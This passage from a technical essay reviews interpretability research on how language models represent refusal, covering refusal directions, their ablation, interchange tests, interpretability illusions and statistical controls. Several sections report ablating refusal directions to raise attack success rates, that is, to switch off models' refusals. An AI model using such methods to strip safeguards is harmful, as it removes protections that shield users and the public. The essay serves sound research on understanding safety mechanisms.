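which is never more than 1 for angles from 0 to 90 degrees, so the model answers. Adding two units of the same direction to the harmless request gives a sum of at least 2, so the model refuses. Every direction in this two-dimensional cone passes both tests, yet the network has a single refusal variable, a + b, and the direction at 45 degrees carries it.

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also ask whether directions are independent. Perpendicular directions may not be independent, because later layers can turn a change along one into a change along the other. In Gemma 2 2B, they separately ablated the original direction and one perpendicular to it on 128 harmful requests. Ablating either one also reduced the other in the activations of later layers.

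They call two directions λ and μ representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the expression of the other unchanged at every layer tested:

cos(x, λ) = cos(x after ablating μ, λ)

cos(x, μ) = cos(x after ablating λ, μ),

where x is the activation at a given layer and cos is cosine similarity. They found several directions that come close to this standard. Ablating any one of them gave a higher ASR than ablating a random direction, though each new direction tended to be less effective than the ones before. In Gemma 2 2B, ASR rose as they ablated more of these directions together, and with four it exceeded the ASR for the original direction. Ablating several directions extracted by the original method from different layers brought no such gain. They conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal.

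The independence test rules out the explanation that each new direction works only by changing the original one, but it does not show that the directions have separate effects all the way to the output. In the example, ablating a leaves b unchanged, and in a stream with thousands of other numbers the cosine similarity would hardly change either, but a and b are still added together. Ablating both lowers the sum further than ablating one, so if some requests started with a higher sum than others, ASR would rise with the number of directions ablated, as it did in Gemma.

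The new directions may also resemble the original one in their effects because Wollschläger and colleagues optimised them towards the model's responses with the original direction ablated or added. They acknowledge that using the same targets for every direction may limit how distinct the mechanisms can be. Their evidence, mainly ASR and a check on cosine similarity, therefore casts doubt on the strong form without refuting it. It supports the weak form, since one direction was often enough and many different ones worked.

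### Refusals for different reasons

A single refusal variable should also account for refusals unrelated to harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tests this with a separate direction for each of its eleven categories in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. In Gemma, most pairs of directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few are nearly perpendicular.

The researchers then steered each model along each direction on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The unmodified model refused half of each kind. In Gemma, every direction raised refusals to at least 92 per cent of both kinds, so the refusal gap stayed close to zero. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. For example, a direction derived from requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it is not human. The researchers conclude that all the directions act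 as a single control knob, but with refusal rates close to 100 per cent, the directions had little room to differ. Weaker steering produced the same overall trade-off, although refusals rose more gradually for some non-safety categories.

Ablation separated the directions much better. The next table gives the share of previously refused harmful prompts that each model no longer refused.

| Direction ablated | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
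|---|---|---|---|
| One category at a time (range of eleven) | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0–14.1% |
| Mixture of all eleven categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

A direction from one category therefore usually fails to switch off refusals in general, while a direction from a mixture often succeeds. This could happen because each kind of refusal has its own variable and the mixture contains a little of each, or because all kinds share a single variable. To see how a shared variable could produce the pattern, suppose that each category's direction is an equal blend of a shared part and a part of its own, that all these parts are perpendicular, and that requests in a category differ from harmless ones only along its direction. Any two categories then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, in line with the typical values in Gemma. Ablating one category's direction on a request from another category removes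 only half of the shared coordinate. Averaging all eleven directions keeps the shared part but shrinks each separate part to an eleventh of its size. Ablating this average removes the whole shared coordinate on a request from any of the eleven categories.

The ablation results count against the strong form only if the direction comes from a single category. For the weak form, they suggest that the choice of prompts matters a great deal. The details are less certain because of an inconsistency in the paper. According to the paper's text, refusals of safety-related requests collapse when the safety direction is ablated, but its figures for the direction from general safety requests are only 12.5, 14.1 and 1.8 per cent in the three models. The researchers also say they do not use these interventions to establish causal mediation.

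### Recognising harm without refusing

The direction might also represent harmfulness rather than refusal, as Arditi and colleagues allow. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, using harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the instruction, the activations for these requests mostly resembled those for other requests of the same harmfulness, but at the last token of the whole prompt, they mostly resembled those for other requests with the same outcome (answered or refused).

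Zhao and colleagues derived a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was about 0.1, but either could cause refusals. At the best layer in Llama 3, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse 94 per cent of harmless requests and the refusal direction made it refuse all of them, so the two were hard to distinguish by refusal rate alone.

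They therefore designed a task in which the directions should have opposite effects. After each request, they asked whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise. A model that comes to regard a harmless request as harmful should change its answer to "Certainly", while one that merely becomes readier to refuse should keep saying "No". These are the main results for Qwen2:

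| Request | Usual answer | Steering | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | Add harmfulness direction | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | "No" | Add refusal direction | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Subtract harmfulness direction | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Subtract refusal direction | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

This evidence is still a rate measured after steering, but it is more informative than a refusal rate because the two explanations predict different answers. It counts strongly against treating recognition of harm and refusal as one variable. It is consistent with the weak form, and also with the strong form as stated here, because a model can have a separate variable for harmfulness and still have only one for refusal, as in the chain from Harmful to Refuse to Opening.

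The experiment also leaves some doubt about what the refusal direction represents. Subtracting it from harmless requests tended to change "No" to "Certainly", although the requests were no more harmful than before. Zhao and colleagues infer that the direction mainly encodes surface-level signals of refusal. It might also encode a general tendency to say no.

### Could several directions feed one control point?

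A version of the strong form is still consistent with all these results. The model might detect harm, missing information and other grounds for refusal along separate directions, then combine them in one later variable, such as the sum a + b, that determines the reply. This would explain why many directions can cause refusal, why they can be independent, and why steering along them has such similar effects.

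Some evidence fits this explanation. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more alike. Cheng and colleagues found that three quite different refusal directions act through largely the same later connections. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu recovered 94.2 per cent of the lost refusal log-odds by restoring one coordinate, though they caution that this does not make all natural refusal one-dimensional.

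*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares reasons for refusal most directly. It uses 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, the model refuses one prompt because it lacks the knowledge to answer and another for safety reasons, and the other two are answerable versions of these. The directions for the two kinds of refusal have cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 in six models, measured at the layer where they are most alike. Along a direction specific to knowledge refusals, the two kinds separate clearly only in the last layers. Son and colleagues propose that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies why.

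They also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the one midway between them. This adds no evidence beyond the directions' cosine similarity, c, because the projection always equals √((1 + c)/2). Even perpendicular directions would score 0.71. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals was right about knowledge refusals 80 to 86 per cent of the time, but one trained on knowledge refusals was right about safety refusals only 58 to 63 per cent of the time, which suggests that the overlap is incomplete. None of these measures shows whether both kinds of refusal depend on the same coordinate.

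A restoration experiment would come closer to settling whether the independent directions all act through the proposed control coordinate. The experiment would ablate the directions one at a time in an early layer, then restore the coordinate in a later layer. If every direction feeds the coordinate, restoring it should bring refusal back whichever direction was ablated. If refusal returns for only some of the directions, the rest must reach the output by another route. The result should hold for each request, because an average could hide a small group of refusals that use a separate route.

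### Swapping a coordinate between two refused requests

An interchange test can be used to study the same question without damaging the model first. Most swaps in this literature are between harmful and harmless requests. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), for example, replaces a layer's whole state on a harmful prompt with its state on a harmless one. This changes both the reason for refusal and the decision, so it can't show which of them a component carries. A swap between two requests that the model refuses for different reasons is more informative.

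Son and colleagues' prompts would suit this test. One of their templates asks how to find a target's phone number. The request is impossible to answer if the target is fictional, intrusive if it is a private person, and would be harmless if it were, say, an ordinary business. Son and colleagues kept only sets in which all six models refused both prompts they should refuse and answered the other two, so each prompt's normal outcome is known.

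Suppose the test swaps one coordinate, z, at the tokens that end every prompt. Under the strong form, z encodes the single variable Refuse. Under the rival hypothesis, the model has separate variables for knowledge and safety, either of which can cause a refusal, and z encodes only the safety variable.

| Base | Source of z | One refusal variable | Separate variables, z carries safety | z has no effect |
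|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety refusal | Knowledge refusal | refuses | answers | refuses |
| Knowledge refusal | Safety refusal | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Safety control | Knowledge refusal | refuses | answers | answers |
| Knowledge refusal | Safety control | answers | refuses | refuses |
| Safety refusal | Safety control | answers | answers | refuses |
| Safety control | Safety refusal | refuses | refuses | answers |

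The main test is the top row, where z in the intrusive request takes its value from a request about a fictional person. If z holds only "this is unsafe", the swap should remove the reason for refusing, and the model should answer. If z holds "refuse", both requests already have the same value, and the model should still refuse. A refusal alone does not establish the strong form, because the model would also refuse if z had no effect. The swaps with answerable prompts rule that out. A coordinate that carries only safety would match the one-variable model in three of the six rows, and a coordinate with no effect would match it in two. On the last two rows alone, which correspond to the usual comparison of harmful and harmless requests, the safety coordinate would score 100 per cent.

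If z alone determined the decision, as the strong form claims, its value on any refused request would be high enough to cause a refusal on any other request. Lower values of z on knowledge refusals therefore could not explain a failure in the top row. If those values caused refusal only in combination with activity elsewhere in the network, the strong form would be false.

Running the swaps at every layer would also test whether separate reasons for refusing feed into a single variable that controls refusal in a later layer. If they do, swaps in early layers should match the predictions for separate variables, and swaps of some coordinate in a later layer should match the predictions for a single variable. The labels should include the reason the model gives as well as whether it refuses. If a swap changes a privacy refusal into "I have no information about this person", the coordinate carries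 at least part of the reason, even though the refusal rate has not changed.

A negative result for one direction would not rule out the strong form, since the researcher might have chosen the wrong direction. A sensible study would also test the direction from mixed categories and directions learned by distributed alignment search, with separate prompts for learning and testing. Swapping the whole state at the same tokens would show how much any coordinate there could change the replies. If even that left the replies unchanged, the decision would have to depend on other tokens or on later layers, and the test would provide no evidence about z.

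## When does a high score fail to show that the mechanism is right?

A learned coordinate could pass every swap between safety refusals and knowledge refusals even if it plays no part in how the model ordinarily refuses. The function that locates the coordinate may perform a computation that the model does not, or the swap may activate a pathway that no real request uses. Similarly, the more faithful of two circuits can match the model's answers less well. Any score can also be high by luck, especially if it is the best of many.

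### An alignment map that does the work itself

Distributed alignment search (DAS) only rotates activations, which limits how much an alignment map can compute. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this limit. Without it, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves, a perfect map exists between any high-level model and any network that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
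- No two inputs produce the same state at any layer.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to hold the high-level variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The researchers consider these assumptions reasonable, though they acknowledge that the third can fail in theory.

Suppose that requests about yoga, baking, malware and fraud each produce their own state at some layer. A map could label these states (no, yoga), (no, baking), (yes, malware) and (yes, fraud), where the first entry is the value of Refuse. Copying the first entry from the malware request to the yoga request gives (yes, yoga), a label that no request has. The map still has to turn this label back into a state, but any unused state that makes the model refuse will do. With states chosen this way, every swap matches the prediction. This requires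 only that different requests have different states and that some state leads to each reply.

The researchers tested how easily such maps can be learned, using the indirect-object task and Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints from throughout training. Their high-level model had one variable, the order of the names in the sentence. They tried models with 31 to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest learn the task. With a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was perfect at every size, even when the weights were still random. The largest model began to perform the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map reached near-perfect IIA at every step. The theorem assumes a network that performs the task, but these maps also reached high IIA in networks that could not perform it.

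One reply is to restrict the map. With linear maps, accuracy in the largest Pythia model rose roughly in line with the model's own performance, as one would hope. But the researchers found no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Some linear maps scored higher than the model's task accuracy, which suggests they too had learned part of the task.

Another reply is to test the map on new inputs. The theorem only guarantees that a map exists, not that it can be learned from limited data or that it would generalise. When the training and test sentences used different names, test accuracy was low. The same kind of map did well on new sentences with familiar names, so the test inputs have to differ in kind from the training inputs.

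In a refusal study, one could fit the map to requests about fraud and malware, then test it on requests about harassment and weapons. One could also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. That copy can't write a reply, so the comparison must use the logits of a refusal token and a compliance token. If Refuse scored equally well there, the map would be computing the decision itself. A base model, which has not been trained to refuse, is a more demanding comparison but harder to interpret. It may have learned to recognise harm from ordinary text, so a high score for Harmful could be genuine. A high score for Refuse would be much more suspicious, because a base model seldom refuses.

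### A direction that wakes an unused pathway

Restricting the map to one direction doesn't remove the problem. For a swap along a direction to change the output, the direction must differ between the two inputs, and later layers must respond to changes along it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that a direction can get these properties from two unrelated sources. A disconnected direction differs between the inputs, but later layers ignore it. A dormant direction can change the output, but has the same value on both inputs. Their average, rescaled to unit length, is

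v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2.

In an invented model, a layer has a disconnected coordinate d and a dormant coordinate r. Another part of the model supplies a signal s, and the model refuses when r + s is at least 1. Swapping along v has the following effects.

| Request | Swap | d | r | s | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | answers |
| Harmful | None | 4 | 0 | 1 | refuses |
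| Harmless | Along v, from harmful | 2 | 2 | 0 | refuses |
| Harmful | Along v, from harmless | 2 | −2 | 1 | answers |
| Harmless | Whole layer, from harmful | 4 | 0 | 0 | answers |
| Harmful | Whole layer, from harmless | 0 | 0 | 1 | refuses |

The direction v scores 100 per cent as the variable Refuse, although s alone determines whether the unmodified model refuses. The direction would also pass the usual ablation and addition tests. Removing it from the harmful request gives the same state as the swap in the fourth row, and adding enough of it to the harmless request gives the state in the third row. New requests would not reveal the problem if d also separated them. Swapping the whole layer exposes the problem because r stays at zero.

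Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common inside MLPs because an MLP's hidden layer affects the rest of the model only through a matrix that compresses it to the size of the residual stream. In GPT-2, the hidden layer is four times as wide as the stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected. Using DAS, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in one of GPT-2's MLP layers that seemed to encode a name's position in the indirect-object task, although earlier analysis had found that this layer contributed almost nothing. They found similar directions in a factual recall task.

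They also consider a more charitable reading, in which the layer contains two real signals that normally cancel and the swap changes only one of them. They think this unlikely, because it would have to happen in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components. For comparison, they found another direction for name position, and further experiments confirmed that the model does use it. They conclude that swaps in the residual stream are less prone to the problem.

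Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), including several researchers who developed DAS, argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that these directions reflect real facts about distributed representations, not illusions, and that the test for an illusion rejects good explanations. The test splits a direction into a part that the next step uses and a part that it doesn't, then checks whether swapping only the part it uses has much less effect than swapping the whole direction.

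Their example is a tiny network from the original paper. On input x, its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues regard the third unit as a correct place to swap, and a mixture of the first two as a misleading one. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the third unit gives 5. Swapping only the part of it that affects the output gives 1.8, so the test rejects the correct direction.

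That result depends on the length of the vector. The part that the output reads is shorter than a unit vector, and Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to unit length. They claim in a footnote that this would make the apparent illusion larger, but working it through gives the opposite result:

| Direction | Full swap | Part read by the output, as it is | Part read by the output, rescaled |
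|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Mixture of the first two units | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Both directions pass with rescaling, but the misleading direction does better than the correct one without it. The example shows that the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, where the output depends on the hidden units along only one direction. It does not show that the test fails in a real MLP, whose output has hundreds of dimensions.

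Wu and colleagues' reply is stronger on the GPT-2 evidence. In the MLP layers, the learned directions had an IIA of only 0.0 to 4.2 per cent, while the model's accuracy on the task was 91.6 per cent. Wu and colleagues interpret the low IIA as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had measured the fraction of the logit difference that the swap removed, which can be large even when the model still prefers the same name.

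This makes the GPT-2 result less worrying for people who use IIA, but v in the invented model is misleading despite its perfect IIA. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, some learned directions were more accurate than a swap of the whole state, which suggests that misleading directions with high scores also occur in practice.

Most refusal directions are computed as a difference between average activations in the residual stream, so this risk is modest for them. It is greater when researchers optimise a direction inside an MLP for its effect on refusal. Steering results are weaker evidence still, because adding even a purely dormant direction could make a model refuse.

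### A faithfulness score that prefers the worse circuit

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, from October 2026, measures how often the more faithful of two equal-sized circuits is the worse one. Its main faithfulness score is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the circuit's probabilities q are from the model's probabilities p:

KL = Σ p log(p / q).

A lower divergence means a more faithful circuit. The researchers measured divergence on 100 prompts, then used another 100 to measure how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model, even when the model was wrong. For one task, they instead measured how often the circuit's answer was correct. They count a pair of circuits as misranked if the more faithful one does worse on this second measure.

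The experiments applied four automatic methods of finding circuits to four tasks in pretrained language models. EAP and EAP-IG estimate the importance of each connection from gradients, ACDC removes connections after testing them by patching, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The table gives the share of pairs that KL misranked for each way of replacing the signals outside the circuit.

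| Method | Values from another prompt | Mean values | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The first column is the most informative, because the test of answers also used values from other prompts. EAP-IG has the highest rate in that column. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used this method, which comes from Hanna and colleagues, to find refusal circuits.

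Some of these reversals are minor. With values from other prompts, the average loss from choosing the more faithful circuit was between 0.87 and 1.96 percentage points, or about one or two prompts in 100, so many pairs were nearly tied and a different set of prompts might have reversed their order. Some losses were larger in another experiment, where the researchers made alternative circuits by exchanging some components of known ones, without any search. Of the 2,879 misranked pairs from pretrained models there, again with values from other prompts, 333 had a loss of at least five points.

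The two measures can also disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a model has a 55 per cent chance of opening with a refusal and a 45 per cent chance of answering. The corresponding figures are 48 and 52 per cent for circuit A, and 90 and 10 per cent for circuit B. The KL divergence from the model is 0.01 for A and 0.41 for B, so A is far more faithful by this measure. But under greedy decoding, the model and B both refuse, while A answers. Which circuit is better depends on whether the aim is to explain the model's probabilities or its replies.

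The researchers propose that misranking also arises because the components in a circuit receive unfamiliar inputs when all the signals outside it are replaced. Some circuits perform better on such inputs than others, whether or not they are closer to the model's ordinary computation. To test this, the researchers restored some of the original signals outside both circuits in 100 misranked pairs, trying up to 50 combinations for each pair. In 96 pairs, at least one combination corrected the ranking, and the correction held on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of outside connections was enough. This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to misranking, but it would be stronger with a count of how often the same search can overturn a correct ranking.

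In a refusal study, a researcher might choose one circuit over another of the same size because it recovers more of the refusal log-odds, even though the other refuses more of the requests that the full model refuses. Comparing them with random circuits would not reveal this, because both could easily score higher. The researcher would have to generate complete replies to held-out harmful and harmless requests, then compare each circuit's decisions with the model's, request by request. Even perfect agreement would be evidence only about behaviour, a limit the researchers acknowledge in their own measure.

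### The best score out of many

Suppose 100 independent swaps, using 200 different requests, give 80 matches. The exact binomial 95 per cent confidence interval for the true accuracy is roughly 71 to 87 per cent. If the model refuses 90 per cent of the requests, a component with no effect would score 82 per cent, which is within that interval.

The interval is valid only if the researcher chose the component before seeing the results. Suppose each of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 attention heads had a true accuracy of 65 per cent, with independent errors. If a researcher tested each head on 100 swaps, there would be a 59 per cent chance that at least one scored 80 or more, and the usual interval for that head would exclude its true accuracy. Real heads tested on the same swaps tend to have correlated errors, which usually makes the inflation of the top score smaller but doesn't remove it.

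The simplest remedy is to test the chosen head on new requests, where its expected score would again be 65. If none are available, the researcher can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of error by the number of candidates. For the best of 1,152 heads, this widens the interval for 80 matches to about 60–93 per cent.

Researchers also tend to look at results as they arrive and stop when these seem convincing. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts intervals that allow for this. After n swaps, the simplest version puts the true average within

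√(log(2/δₙ) / (2n)), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²),

of the observed one. Here δ is the total permitted chance of error, such as 5 per cent. The formula gives each n a smaller share δₙ of it, and the shares add up to δ. With probability at least 95 per cent, the true value therefore lies inside all of the intervals, whenever the researcher stops.

| Method, for 80 matches in 100 swaps | 95% interval | What it allows |
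|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 71–87% | One component and a fixed number of swaps |
| Exact binomial with Bonferroni correction | 60–93% | Choosing the best of 1,152 components |
| Hoeffding bound | 66–94% | Any score between 0 and 1, with a fixed number of swaps |
| Hoeffding bound at every n | 54–100% | Checking after every swap and stopping at any time |

The last interval is too wide to be very useful, so Asiaee recommends a version based on betting. For each possible average m, one imagines a gambler who bets on whether the next score will be above or below m, at odds that would be fair if m were correct. If m is correct, the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20, so one can exclude every m that would have allowed this. The intervals narrow quickly when the scores vary little. For a 13-head version of the indirect-object circuit, this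 method needed 102 tests to establish an average recovery of at least 90 per cent, compared with 1,875 for the Hoeffding version.

The method also lets researchers look for failures by testing some kinds of request more often. Suppose 10 per cent of the requests in the target population are in languages other than English, but a researcher who notices failures there makes them 20 per cent of the tests. If each of those results is weighted by 1/2 and each English result by 90/80, the weighted average still estimates accuracy in the original population. The researcher continues to draw a fixed share of tests from that population so that no weight becomes too large.

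A narrow interval applies only to the stated population of inputs and interventions. In one of Asiaee's experiments, a compressed image classifier agreed with the original about 98 per cent of the time when each of its units had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but only 56 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent. Asiaee stresses that the method reliably estimates a chosen score but cannot show that the score measures the right mechanism.

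### A circuit is an estimate too

An interval for a circuit's score doesn't show how much the circuit would change with different data. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, from June 2026, separates several kinds of variation. To study the effect of sampling, the researchers drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and found a circuit for each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. A new method, which follows each activation's changes more closely as the input moves from corrupted to clean, gave overlaps at least about as high as EAP-IG's and often higher.

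The wording of the prompts made a more fundamental difference. The researchers found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts testing subject-verb agreement. The prompts came from several templates, which fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. More data would make an average over the templates more stable, but that average might not describe what the model does with any one template. The researchers doubt that anyone could find a complete circuit for a task with countless possible wordings.

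They consider large differences in faithfulness between individual prompts mostly harmless, because the most extreme percentages tend to come from prompts where the model's own effect is small. A refusal study could have the same problem with requests that the model barely refuses.

Comparisons between circuits can also make them look more stable than they are. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compares circuits from an ordinary model and from one with three quarters of its weights fixed at zero, both of which predict the next step of a logical proof. When Sheng and Fu used a fixed rule to break ties between equally scored heads, the top ten heads in each model overlapped heavily. The overlap fell sharply when they broke ties at random. For example, if only four heads have distinct scores and a program fills the other six places in list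 order, two unrelated models can share six heads. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low and sometimes close to that of a random baseline.

A study that finds a refusal circuit using direct questions in English could miss the parts that refuse the same requests inside a story or in Thai. To check this, it could find a separate circuit for each form of request and test each circuit on the other forms. If it claims that two categories of harm share a circuit, it should report how it broke ties and how much random circuits of the same sizes overlap.

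### Matching controls to errors

The main controls detect different errors, so a study should choose them according to how it found its component or circuit.

| Control in a refusal study | Result that should cause concern | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out requests with new topics, wordings and languages | The score falls sharply, or two circuits change places | A disconnected coordinate that also separates the new requests |
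| Random components of matched size | They score nearly as well as the chosen one | A better circuit of the same size |
| Untrained model, or base model before refusal training | The same map finds Refuse there | A dormant pathway that exists only in the trained chat model |
| Limit on the map, from one direction to several to non-linear | Only the most flexible map scores well | A single direction that wakes a dormant pathway |
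| Swap of the whole component | The component has less effect than one direction inside it | Two real signals that normally cancel |

A random control has to match the tested component in how it was selected as well as in size. If a researcher chose the best of 1,152 heads and compared it with a single random direction, the head would have an advantage from being selected. A fairer comparison would draw 1,152 random directions, choose the best on the same requests used to choose the head, and test both on new requests. Researchers who train a direction should likewise give the untrained or base model the same number of training pairs, starting points and attempts.

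## What may one conclude from a partial score?

Suppose a study runs these controls on a coordinate z that supposedly carries Refuse and finds nothing wrong, but measures an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of only 75 per cent. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether an analysis that scores 70 per cent is mostly successful or whether the high-level model could be completely misleading. Both are possible, because very different networks can produce the same average.

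### Four networks that score 75 per cent

A hypothetical chat model receives equal numbers of direct questions and requests set inside a story, and it refuses half of each. The claim that z carries Refuse has an accuracy of 75 per cent in each of the following versions.

- The claim is true only of direct questions. On a story, the model ignores z and decides by some other route, so swapping z never changes the response. The prediction is then right half the time, when the base and source get the same response anyway.
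- The high-level model lacks a variable. On direct questions, z is 0 if the request is harmless and 4 if it is harmful, and the model refuses when z is above 2. On stories, all three numbers are higher by 4, so a z of 4 leads to a refusal on a direct question and to an answer on a story.
- The model uses two mechanisms. Both z and another coordinate, w, carry the decision on every request, but the model reads z for half of the topics and w for the rest.
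- The claim is exactly right, but whoever labels the responses gets a quarter of them wrong.

| Swap | Direct questions only | Missing variable | Two mechanisms | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From direct question to direct question | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| From story to direct question | 100% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| From direct question to story | 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| From story to story | 50% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
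| Accuracy for any one base request | 100% or 50% | 75% | 100% or 50% | about 75% |
| Failed swaps that match after relabelling | 0% | 0% | 0% | 75% |

Sorting the swaps by form identifies two of these networks. If the claim holds only for direct questions, every failure has a story as its base. If a variable is missing, every failure combines a direct question with a story. Sorting by form doesn't reveal the two mechanisms, because they handle different topics. Counting failures for each base request would reveal them, since half of the requests never fail. Swapping w would then work on the requests where swapping z had not. Noise is the only one of the four problems that better labelling can remove.

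Likewise, the 78 per cent score in the earlier toy model did not show that every failure had a type B source. A researcher should also try other alignment maps before concluding that the high-level model is wrong, since Geiger and colleagues turned an imperfect score into a perfect one just by rotating the coordinates.

### Finding the groups from the failures

Researchers seldom know in advance which groups to compare. *Bucketing the Good Apples* describes a way to find them from the swap results. It treats each input as a point and links two inputs if the swaps between them match the prediction in both directions. It searches for a large group in which at least 98 per cent of the possible links exist. It uses only inputs that the network gets right, so that ordinary mistakes don't count against the high-level model.

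The researchers demonstrate this on GPT-2 small, which they fine-tuned to decide whether a formula is true. The answer is "true" if p and q both hold, or if r holds. Their first high-level model had only one variable, the final answer, and scored about 0.78 at one place in layer 7. Most of the inputs in the well-explained group had "p and q" false, so the answer depended only on r. In the remaining inputs, "p and q" was true.

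A place that carried only r would produce this pattern. Swaps within either group would always match, and swaps between the groups would match half the time. Each condition is true in half of the inputs, so "p and q" is true in a quarter of them, and the expected accuracy is

(0.75² + 0.25²) × 100% + 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 50% = 81%,

which is close to the observed score. The failures therefore suggested adding "p and q" to the high-level model. With that variable, the researchers found another place where the score was nearly perfect. They also found an earlier place with an intermediate score, and repeating the procedure there identified p as the next missing variable.

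A search for groups can also find one by luck. The researchers guard against this by training a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, and it succeeds on inputs not used in the search. The size of a group also helps distinguish a real one from a lucky one. With 1,000 requests and independent labelling errors in a quarter of the swaps, the largest set without a failure would typically have fewer than 20 members, compared with 500 in the invented network with a missing variable.

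For refusal, the group must also contain both refused and answered requests. If it contains only refused requests, every swap should leave the model refusing, so a component that has no effect on refusal would pass every test.

### Restricting and combining accounts

Once one knows the groups, one can restrict the claim to the group where it works or use a different high-level model for each group. Pîslar and colleagues develop the second option. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, and tested which quantities each layer carried. They could find each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total at layer 11. In between, partial sums such as X + Y had intermediate scores, and they infer that the network represents different quantities for different inputs at these layers.

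A high-level model whose only variable is the total scored 100 per cent at every layer. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model, because it makes no claim about the steps between the input and the answer. They therefore report two numbers for any account. Its faithfulness is its IIA, and its strength is

strength = 1 − (inputs left to the trivial model / all inputs).

Pîslar and colleagues set a minimum IIA and assign as many inputs as they can to one of the informative models while meeting that minimum. They repeat this with the remaining inputs and models, then assign any leftover inputs to the trivial model. Geiger and colleagues had earlier searched for the largest set of inputs without any failures. Pîslar and colleagues consider that too rigid, since a single failed swap disqualifies a set.

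They also tested the procedure on a logic task with 64 possible inputs. When they required an IIA of 100 per cent, single models covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75 per cent and another 88 per cent. When they required only 80 per cent, all the models, single or combined, covered every input, so that threshold did not help in choosing between the hypotheses.

In the invented network where z matters only for direct questions, this approach would give a claim with an accuracy of 100 per cent and a strength of 50 per cent. That is more informative than an accuracy of 75 per cent for all requests. However, if the inputs are divided by the results of swaps, the account can't be used to predict the result for an untested request until someone finds a rule for assigning new inputs to a group.

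The score for each part also counts only swaps between inputs in that part. In the invented network with the missing variable, scoring direct questions and stories separately raises the accuracy of each to 100 per cent, because it discards the swaps between them, where all the failures occur. Those swaps were the evidence that the form of the request changes the threshold. Splitting the inputs into k equal groups keeps only one in k of the original pairs. If every request had its own group, each could be swapped only with itself, and as Geiger and colleagues note, IIA is then the same as ordinary accuracy on inputs and outputs.

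### Right on average and right in the worst case

IIA is an average, but there are other ways to measure how well a simple causal model approximates a complicated one. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, begin with the worst case. Let d(i, u) be the distance between what the network does and what the high-level model predicts, for intervention i on input u. In simplified notation, three of their measures are

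- the worst case: max over i and u of d(i, u)
- the expected error of the worst intervention: max over i of Σ_u Pr(u) d(i, u)
- the chance of a serious error: max over i of Pr(d(i, u) ≥ β), for some chosen size β.

*Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, gives a more general recipe. The researcher chooses a distance measure, a probability distribution over interventions and a statistic that summarises the results. Scoring each result as right or wrong and averaging over interventions and inputs gives IIA.

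The choice of summary can reverse the conclusion. Suppose 1 per cent of the test requests are in a rare language. Setting Refuse to "yes" always has the predicted effect, but setting it to "no" fails on every request in the rare language and on 2 per cent of the others.

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| IIA, with both interventions equally common | 98.5% |
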